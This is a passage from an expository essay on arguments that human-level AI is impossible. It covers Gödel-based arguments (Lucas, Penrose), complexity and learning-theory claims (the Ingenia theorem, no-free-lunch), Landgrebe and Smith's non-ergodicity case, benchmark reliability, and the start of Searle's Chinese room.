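Gödel used this code to construct a sentence, usually called G, which means "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system could prove G, it could also check that proof by arithmetic and so prove that G has a proof. But that is the negation of G, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

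Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic fails to prove some arithmetical truth. This is the first incompleteness theorem. The second follows because the same reasoning can be carried out inside the system, which therefore proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If the system could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

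### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. His argument runs:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it can't produce as true.
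3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So there is something that a mind can do and this machine can't.
5. The same applies to every other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An obvious reply is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas answers that this produces a different machine, with a different G. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences forever would do so by some rule, and the enlarged system would have its own G.

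Turing had objected that a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines. Lucas thought this missed the point. He argued that anyone who believes the mind is a machine must name one machine that can do everything a mind can, and that every candidate fails. He expected machines to outdo people in many ways, admitted that the question that defeats them is "niggling", and did not claim that minds are superior.

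He claimed that nobody can program a mind, but he didn't think that only humans could have one. He allowed that a sufficiently complicated device might turn out to have "a mind of its own", but said that it would then no longer count as a machine.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

The trouble is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, criticising an earlier version of the argument, pointed out that the machine can prove that conditional statement too. The person outdoes the machine only if the person also knows that the system is consistent.

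People have good reason to think that simple systems are consistent. Nearly all mathematicians trust the standard axioms of arithmetic, and a stronger system can prove them consistent. But a machine can use the stronger system too. A machine that matched a mathematician would also be vastly more complicated than those axioms. Someone given all the numbers in a large neural network could in principle write down a Gödel sentence for it, but would have no way of knowing whether the network would ever contradict itself. People have misjudged much simpler systems. Lucas himself mentions early set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

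Lucas saw this difficulty and replied that people may reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds. He accepted that a consistent machine could not reach this conclusion about itself, but wrote that "for a mind which is not a machine no such conclusion follows". This reply assumes what he was trying to prove, that the mind is not a machine. If a person can rely on informal grounds, a program could also hold some beliefs that way and keep them apart from what it has proved. Current language models already do something like this when they answer, as textbooks do, that the G of standard arithmetic is true, without having derived it from the axioms.

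Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system has no unprovable sentence. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are more like malfunctions, because people withdraw them when they notice them and aren't willing to assert just anything.

Lucas is right that people can contradict themselves without going on to assert just anything, but the same is true of language models. A model can contradict itself about a date and correct itself when challenged, without then asserting that 0 = 1. The computer running the model can do every multiplication correctly even when the model's sentences contradict one another. Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them. Perhaps it would apply to the claims that survived every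 correction, but to use the theorem against the machine, a person would have to know that those claims were consistent.

### What Gödel himself concluded

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains his position using three collections of statements. F contains everything that a given formal system can prove, T contains all mathematical truths, and K contains everything that an idealised human mind could prove. Write Con(F) for the statement that F is consistent, and F ⊆ T for the statement that everything in F is true. The second incompleteness theorem gives

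$$F \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Con}(F) \in T \ \text{ but } \ \mathrm{Con}(F) \notin F$$

If the idealised mind can also *prove* that everything in F is true, then it can prove Con(F), and so

$$K(F \subseteq T) \;\Rightarrow\; F \neq K$$

where K(…) means that the mind can prove what is in the brackets. Lucas needs F ≠ K for every system, without this condition. But there could be a system that proves exactly what people can prove, though nobody could ever prove that it was correct. In that case, Gödel wrote, the mind would be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

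Gödel therefore claimed only that either the idealised mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical truths that mind can never prove, or both. He believed the first and hoped someone would eventually prove it, but he didn't think he had.

Koellner tested this by writing explicit rules for F, K and T. He was generous to Lucas's side and let the idealised mind know every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. These rules are enough to prove Gödel's either-or claim. But earlier results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson imply that they are not enough to prove that the mind surpasses every machine. A defender of Lucas would need a further assumption, and Koellner thinks his rules already include every assumption that Lucas's side had used.

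### Penrose's stronger version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in 1989. His book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) added a new version, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found much more interesting than the old one. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) restates it roughly like this:

1. A mathematician supposes, "I am F", meaning that the system F captures every method of proof that people could ever use.
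2. These methods are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths. So if the supposition is right, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added to it. If the supposition is right, F′ is sound too.
4. In that case the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But the mathematician has just derived that sentence from "I am F", and F′ should include everything that the mathematician can derive from "I am F".
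6. This is a contradiction, so the mathematician is not F.

The mathematician only has to trust human proof in general. Nobody has to inspect F to establish that it is consistent, a requirement that was the weak point in Lucas's argument.

Chalmers objected that this trust is the problem, because any system that knows itself to be sound runs into contradiction. The sentence "No mathematician can prove this sentence," which is similar to Gödel's, shows why. If mathematicians know that everything they can prove is true, they know that none of them can prove this sentence, because a provable version would be false. But that reasoning looks like a proof of the sentence. The contradiction arises without assuming that mathematicians are machines, so it can't be evidence that they are not.

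Penrose replied that the trust is harmless if it covers only statements that a particular computation never stops, which the paradoxical sentences are not. Later logicians were not persuaded that this saves the argument. Shapiro writes in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that it still seems to rely on unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these notions either break the reasoning or add assumptions that an opponent can reject. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly. He found a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but he considers the resulting argument implausible.

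Penrose's other defence is that, although mathematicians might be following a procedure they can't recognise as sound, this is far-fetched. He argues that natural selection would have had to give people a procedure good enough for advanced set theory, even though set theory was no use to their ancestors. He thinks selection instead favoured a general ability to understand, which in his view no computer can have. He looked for a physical explanation of this ability, in processes that computers can't simulate.

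Machine learning makes his alternative less far-fetched. Training regularly produces programs that nobody can certify as sound, and the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was general-purpose. The comparison is imperfect, since such a model is trained on a great deal of existing mathematics, which early humans did not have. Penrose had also argued that anyone who knew the mechanism that produced such a procedure could work out the corresponding formal system. Even if that is true, they would not necessarily know that everything the system proves is true.

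### Accurate, trusted or human-level

A recent theorem uses Gödel's method for a narrower purpose. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that may answer a question or decline to answer it, and they define three properties:

- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people **trusts** the system if they assume that it is accurate.
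- The system has **human-level reasoning** if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version of the proof, the system, A, always gives the same reply to the same question and never takes for ever to reply. Someone then writes this program, D:

```
ask A whether D eventually stops
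if A answers "yes", loop for ever
otherwise, stop
```

If A answers "yes", D never stops, so the answer is false. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes", which means that D does stop. "No" would also be false, so A has to decline to answer. But people who trust A to be accurate can follow these steps and conclude that D stops, so they have solved a problem that A can't.

The result also holds when A has a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program about which A must decline to answer unless A runs for almost T steps, although people who trust A can show in a few lines that the program doesn't stop within T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to checking whether a program ever does something harmful, provided that A does nothing harmful while checking.

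The theorem describes a trade-off and doesn't limit what a system can do. Suppose system A is accurate but people stop trusting it. A can still do everything it did before, but people lose their proof that program D stops, because that proof assumed A was accurate. Under the definition of human-level reasoning, the standard a system must meet therefore depends on what people assume about it.

The theorem also does not separate people from machines, because a second AI system that trusted A could work out that D stops. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to establish a gap between human reasoning and all AI. A single false answer violates their definition of accuracy, so the theorem places no limit on today's language models, which make mistakes. It matters more to anyone who hopes for a very capable system that is never wrong and that everyone can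 assume is never wrong. Such a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems.

### How hard it is to find proofs

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, use limit theorems to argue that AI will not make it much easier to settle open mathematical questions, because finding proofs is inherently hard for any computing system. They think it is hard for people for essentially the same reason, so they are not defending human uniqueness.

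Their argument has three premises. First, finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and theorems about computation accurately measure how hard it is. Second, it is very hard by this measure. No program can correctly determine, for every statement in the systems mathematicians normally use, whether it has a proof. A program can check all possible proofs one by one, but the search never ends if the statement has no proof. Third, people cannot build a computer that solves problems this hard, at least if it has to handle every case.

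Restricting the subject doesn't always help. A program can settle every statement about adding whole numbers, as long as multiplication isn't involved. But for any such program, some statements of n symbols take more than

$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could require more than 2<sup>1024</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>308</sup>.

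These worst-case theorems show that every program does badly on *some* statements, which need not be the ones mathematicians care about. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously and give an example of how it could be true. Numbers one less than a power of two can be tested for primality with a special method that is faster than the methods for numbers in general. The open questions people choose might also be unusually easy, or unusually hard.

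The two authors therefore looked at what computers had achieved by 2024. In the 1990s a program settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. In its successful run, which took eight days, it tried about 2.6 million ways of rewriting equations and found a 13-line derivation. In 2016 another program proved that if someone colours each whole number up to 7,825 red or blue, three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². The proof took up more than 200 terabytes. A third system combined a language model with an automatic scorer and improved a result in combinatorics after about 2.5 million rounds of suggestions.

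Dean and Naibo call all three results brute force, meaning that a program generated candidates and tested them. They add that the results were logically simple, because finding one finite object was enough to establish each. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a certain test, which no amount of testing individual numbers can prove. They wrote that the settling of a high-profile problem by automated methods using something like brute force, if it ever happens, might "still be a long way off".

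Dean and Naibo's list of famous open problems included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. About two years later, in autumn 2026, AI systems played a large part in solving both. Williams reports that on the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

A defender could call these results brute force too, given OpenAI's thousands of agents and the length of the Riemann proof. But nobody could find a proof that long by trying every possibility, and Alpöge's search carried over ideas from a simpler problem, a method that Dean and Naibo contrast with brute force. If "brute force" covers any process that suggests ideas and rejects the bad ones, it also covers much of what mathematicians do, so being limited to it would not restrict programs much.

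The theorems remain true, and the models still cannot solve most open problems. The weak premise is the first, that worst-case theorems accurately measure how hard it is to settle the questions people ask. Dean and Naibo themselves had asked why programs succeed on natural problems after searching only a tiny part of the possibilities. They knew of no systematic answer, and the question is now more pressing.

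### Do the same limits apply to people?

Theorems like Gödel's can show that no single program answers every question of a certain kind, and they can sometimes identify a question that a given program must get wrong or leave unanswered. Showing that people differ from machines in this respect requires a separate argument that people can answer the questions programs can't.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made this point in 1962 with the sentence "This formula cannot be consistently asserted by Lucas." Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, although everybody else can see that it is true and say so. This doesn't show that Lucas is a machine or that his mind is inferior to other people's. Like program A when someone asks it about D, he faces a question about his own answer.

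Mathematicians' actual achievements can't settle the matter either, because all the proofs people have ever written make up a finite text, which some program could print. The claim that the mind surpasses every program therefore has to be about an imaginary mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and never makes a lasting mistake. Koellner accepts this idealisation for the sake of argument, but he is sceptical of the terms of the whole debate. The fair comparison for this ideal mathematician is a program that also has unlimited time and memory, which is just as imaginary.

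## Arguments that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data

Even if a program as intelligent as a person could exist, people might not be able to find it among all the possible programs. Two recent arguments conclude that nobody can find it by training a machine on data.

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they allege. Applied to human-level use of language, the possible claims are:

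- No program could do it.
- A program could do it, but only by taking an impossibly long time.
- A fast enough program exists, but a language model can't learn it from any feasible amount of data.
- A language model can't represent such a program, however long it trains.
- Using language isn't a computation at all.

Penrose's argument from Gödel is of the first kind, and perhaps indirectly of the last. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of arguments, including some that sound stronger, are really about learning. LeCun, for example, thinks machines need an internal model of the world and that language models lack one. A large neural network could represent such a model, so his objection must be that it can't learn one from text.

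### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the boldest claim about learning in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024): they say they have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-level AI by machine learning. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so they do not claim that intelligence is human-only. They are mainly concerned with psychology, where they think researchers are mistaking AI systems for models of the mind.

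The proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has a much easier job than real engineers. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and her data contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists.

Each situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, and so is each behaviour b, though its length is fixed. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains those that a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does slightly better than chance:

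$$\Pr_{s}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by random choice, and ε(n) is the required advantage over chance. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

The advantage can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complicated. An advantage of 1/n² is enough, for example. With two possible behaviours, only one of them human, and situations 100 digits long, A has to be right 50.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia's probability of success only has to meet the same lenient standard. The idea is that if this is infeasible, building a real human-level AI must be too.

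Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and intractable if that number grows faster than any such power. The table compares n² with 2<sup>n</sup> on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2<sup>n</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 millionths of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
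| 50 | 2.5 millionths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 millionths of a second | 40 trillion years |

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples that pair a string x with a single digit y, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. This looks easy, but in 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is intractable. (Like most such results, this depends on the assumption that certain famous problems have no fast solution. Nearly all experts believe this, but it is unproven.)

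Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. She gives her method the puzzle's examples, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
2. She tests the resulting program on new examples.
3. She repeats this a number of times and keeps the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise she answers that none does.

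She would quickly reach the right answer almost every time, which Hirahara's result rules out, so she can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues named this conclusion the Ingenia theorem.

They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", and that anyone who finds one very human-like isn't testing it hard enough. They don't think building a mind piece by piece would help. If engineers had fast ways to make the pieces and put them together, they would have a fast way to make the whole.

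### Easy members of a hard class

The proof doesn't use any facts about people. In the formal version, the examples can come from any source that a reasonably fast program could imitate. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof would also show that a machine can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even show that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

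The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known this in broad terms since the 1980s. To apply this result to human-level AI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are hard to learn.

Guerzhoy compares this to a mistake someone could make about a famous hard problem called SAT, which asks whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions. Suppose a host is planning a dinner, and the conditions are:

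- Ann comes or Ben comes.
- Ann stays away or Cara comes.
- Ben stays away or Cara stays away.
- Ben stays away or Ann comes.

If Ann stays away, Ben has to come, but then the last condition requires Ann to come. So Ann comes, which means Cara comes and Ben stays away. This satisfies all four conditions. The host didn't have to try every combination, because each decision forced the next. This always works when every condition has two options, a special case called 2-SAT, and a computer can solve such problems quickly even with thousands of guests. When conditions have three options, ruling one out still leaves a choice, and the number of combinations to try can keep doubling. SAT is intractable in general (on the same unproven assumption), but that doesn't make this dinner impossible to plan.

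Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. This structure doesn't prove that a machine can learn human behaviour in general, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

His objection also undermines their claim that Dr Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Her perfect data help, but she needs a method that works on any pattern, while real engineers only need one that works on human behavior.

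The essayist Gwern argues more generally that predictions of AI's limits based on complexity theory tend to ignore the possibility that more computers could be added and that small advantages in intelligence could have large effects.

### Could human behaviour include the hard cases?

Van Rooij and colleagues do give one reason why human behaviour might be as varied as the proof needs. A person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so a record of human behaviour could include the results of programs that no machine can learn to imitate from examples, such as encryption programs.

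Guerzhoy replies that people can do little of this in their heads. A machine can learn from the intermediate steps if the record includes what people wrote on paper, and leaving those steps out makes the task unnatural. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key, and nobody would call that person unintelligent for failing. Repairing the proof therefore requires finding behaviour that is both unlearnable and important to intelligence.

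According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only patterns that a fast program could generate. But these patterns still include strings of nonsense that no person would produce.

Van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning. They treat the theorem as established and don't answer Guerzhoy's objection. They also argue that AI models don't explain how people think. In a news item from Radboud University, they compare such models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood them. This is a good argument against using a language model as a theory of the mind, but not against building an intelligent machine, since a tide table is useful to a sailor whether or not it explains the tides.

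The performance of current chatbots is evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that today's AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. There are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible replies of 100 characters using only letters and spaces, and almost all of them are gibberish, so a random one would practically never be a reply that a person might give. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply 1% of the time would beat chance by almost a percentage point, and today's models do far better than that. A defender could answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more and more complex, but then it doesn't rule out success at the level of complexity that people deal with.

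Children are another problem for the claim. They come to behave like the people around them after a few years of examples, so at least one kind of learner can do this. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child starts with a human brain, which evolution has already adapted to the task. That is a good reply, but it changes the question to whether engineers can give a machine a suitable starting point.

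Guerzhoy takes the point about evolution further. If a physical process produced people on Earth, and producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either the unproven assumption behind such results is false or something astronomically unlikely happened. He is more inclined to doubt the assumption. But evolution had no target to match, so it may never have had to solve a problem like Dr Ingenia's. His argument is stronger against the claim that nothing could feasibly produce a mind than against the claim that nobody can copy one from examples of its behaviour.

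### The no-free-lunch theorem

The computer scientist Peter Bentley reached a similar conclusion using the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Bill Macready published in 1997. As the Santa Fe Institute explains the theorem, no learning method can be consistently better than any other in every possible situation. At a European Parliament event in October 2017, Bentley argued that AI will never have the general intelligence it would need to pose a significant threat to humanity, according to the Parliament's science and technology assessment body (STOA, 2017). His essay and those of three other panellists appeared in the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018).

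Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. A learner that always predicts the second digit will repeat is right about four of the eight possible strings, and so is one that always predicts it will change. No other strategy does better, because for every string where a prediction is right, there is another with the same first two digits where it is wrong.

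But suppose that only the strings 000, 011, 100 and 111 ever occur. Then the first learner is always right and the second is always wrong. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which have no pattern to learn, but a machine only has to work in the actual world.

The statistician Olle Häggström was on the same panel as Bentley and wrote one of the other essays in the publication. In *A spectacularly uneven AI report*, Häggström (2018) said he didn't think he had ever seen anything quite like its variation in quality. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* answers Bentley's use of the theorem most directly. It calls such theorems uninteresting because nobody needs a machine that performs well in all environments, and doing well in almost all of them, or most, would be enough. It also asks whether some more restrictive theorem might be true.

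The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to brains. If it showed that general intelligence is impossible, it would show that people don't have it either.

The theorem does mean that a learner needs some built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, that suit the world it is in. AlphaGo Zero's convolutional layers, for example, build in the assumption that a shape matters in the same way wherever it appears on the board. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for human-level intelligence, but he knows of no proof that they can't be found.

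### Learning from a past that doesn't repeat

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the nature of living things rather than from the difficulty of computing. They set out the argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in their paper of October 2026. They contrast systems that explicit equations can describe with what they call complex systems, which change as they operate, depend on context and never reach equilibrium with their surroundings. All organisms, including people, are complex systems in this sense. In a conversation, for example, each remark changes the context and what the speakers intend to say next.

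A program trained on past examples has a low average error on those examples. Its makers can expect a similar error on new examples if both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case has the same probability in both. Landgrebe and Smith say this condition is never met for human intelligence, because both people and their environment are non-ergodic.

A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity X, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once:

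$$\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \cdots + X_n}{n} \;\longrightarrow\; E[X] \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

Here X₁, X₂, … are the values of X at successive moments in a single case, so the left side is an average over time. E[X] is the average over all possible cases. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it for years gets an average very close to 3.5, and so do a million people who each roll it once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ or the time average never converges. Observations can then depend on where the process started and what has happened to it since.

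Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

so the gamble seems to grow people's money by 5% a round. But a player who wins about as often as she loses gets a typical factor per round of

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

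which is a loss of about 5%.

Suppose four players start with $100 each and play two rounds, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of wins and losses. They end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible sequences is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players come out ahead, and the average is high because a few of them win enormous amounts.

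This is a good warning about averages, but a program could easily learn the gamble. It could estimate from one player's results that her money is multiplied by 1.5 about half the time and by 0.6 the rest of the time. Those proportions settle as she keeps playing, even though her money never settles to an average. The program could then calculate both averages and advise her to stop. So a process can be non-ergodic and still follow a simple rule that a machine can learn.

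Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is simple, but say it doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. In that case, their argument depends not on non-ergodicity but on a separate claim, that people and their surroundings have too few lasting regularities for a machine to use. No two conversations are the same, but the meanings of most words and what people want from one another change slowly.

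It also doesn't follow that a system will fail just because its success isn't guaranteed. Low error on old examples doesn't guarantee low error on new ones that are different, and the failures can be severe. KataGo, for instance, was superhuman in ordinary Go positions but lost to an odd strategy that hadn't come up in its training. But people don't have a guarantee either. In early 2020, doctors treating COVID-19, which none of them had studied, relied on their knowledge of other infections, which helped in some ways but not in others.

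Landgrebe and Smith reply that a human brain can respond suitably to such situations "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But evolution and years of experience have prepared the brain. Both are finite, and neither included the new situation. Since Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, they can't attribute the brain's ability to anything non-physical. They need to identify something the brain got from evolution or experience that training could never supply.

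They think, for example, that nobody could ever provide suitable training data for practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how that guides most behaviour. Robots in 2026 seem to have learned some of this know-how, although they still do laundry poorly.

### Two theoretical replies

People who think AGI is possible sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. It concerns networks like the small one described earlier, g(x) = Cσ(Ax + b). Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region K, and any margin of error ε above zero. If the network can have as many units as it needs, and σ isn't a polynomial, some choice of the numbers in A, b and C gives

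$$\sup_{x \in K} \lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert < \varepsilon$$

In other words, the network's output is within ε of the right answer everywhere in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, a large enough network could approximate it as closely as anyone likes.

Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find those numbers. Guerzhoy also thinks the real question is what a network can learn rather than what it can represent.

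They add that the theorem applies to a fixed function on a limited range of inputs, while living things deal with changing circumstances and may have no fixed function for a network to approximate. This objection is weaker, because the circumstances can be part of the input. For example, a program that reads today's newspaper can answer "Who is the mayor?" correctly after a new mayor is elected, without being changed.

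The other reply is Deutsch's argument that a computer could simulate a brain. It rests on a principle he proposed in 1985, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. (It would have to be a quantum computer, since ordinary ones can't do this exactly for quantum systems.)

Landgrebe and Smith call Deutsch's principle a conjecture rather than a theorem, and say that modern physics gives only incomplete models of nature. But their main answer is that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting state of a brain. This is a strong objection to any plan to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. Deutsch's argument shows only that AGI is possible in principle, which Landgrebe and Smith can accept.

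A simulation of a brain that did as well as the brain itself would be as intelligent as a person. Another objection is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't forecast what happens in an open environment. This objection fails because a real brain also follows only one course of events and is often wrong about what will happen next.

### Does a machine need a perfect model?

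The difficulty of copying a brain matters only if copying is the only way to get human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith say in the book that it is. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) challenges this in his review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, comparing their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough. AI researchers mostly want a machine that can do what people do, whether or not it works the same way.

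Rapaport also thinks they demand too much accuracy. In the book they write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable. Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

Rapaport sees leaving things out as part of thinking. Every model of the world ignores most of it, and a creature that noticed everything would be too overwhelmed to act. People manage with partial models, so a machine might too.

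Rapaport next asks what kind of impossibility the book establishes. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, and compare their claim to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer no such proof. Rapaport thinks they show at most that no currently known mathematics can model a brain completely. They consider whether new mathematics might help, but say that leading figures have ruled out a big enough breakthrough, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He adds that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

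In 2023 Rapaport thought that language models only seemed to understand, and that a general AI would need to combine them with older methods based on rules and logic. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith haven't ruled out such combinations.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith write that it is "impossible to even begin to collect the gigantic amounts of data" for training a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport, who discusses this claim, was saying that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though without understanding. Language models still make mistakes in conversation, as Landgrebe and Smith can point out, but people do too. Companies collected enough data to train models that can talk about almost any subject, so the difficulty was much smaller than the book suggested.

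### What benchmark scores can show

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI's scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, are unreliable. Many people take the rise in these scores as evidence that AI is approaching human-level intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in publicly available software. The best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the test, partly because models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Test material had got into the training data, which researchers call contamination.

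OpenAI's team had also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith count this against the models. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers a model's score, while contamination raises it, and the audit doesn't show which effect was larger.

SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen in training. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

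They have similar complaints about other tests. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. Models that grade other models' answers tend to prefer longer ones. On a popular website where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. All this fits the popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

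These are good reasons to distrust benchmark scores, but they don't show that the models lack ability. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that it would be a mistake to think bad benchmarks vindicate their thesis. They add in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

They expect better tests, with questions that researchers keep replacing, to show that machines can't cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training material. Landgrebe and Smith's *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* similarly describes language models as merely computing the most likely output, based on enormous collections of text.

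The prediction, taken literally, has already failed. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments could receive about 10<sup>94</sup> different sequences of 20 fragments, so almost every long question is new to it. Landgrebe and Smith probably mean material that is new in a deeper way, such as an unsolved problem. But OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which came nine days after the date on their paper, was new in that sense too. They could still say that mathematics is too orderly to count as a complex system. A better test of their view would be work where circumstances keep changing and nobody can check the answer by computer, such as running a small business for several years.

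## The claim that machines only imitate understanding

Landgrebe and Smith distrust high test scores because they expect better tests to bring the scores down. The philosopher John Searle instead argued that even if a computer could answer questions as well as a person, it still wouldn't understand anything.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. Some AI researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

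Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses an English rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. The sheets contain stories and questions, though he doesn't know that, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, without understanding any of the Chinese.

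The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lays the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

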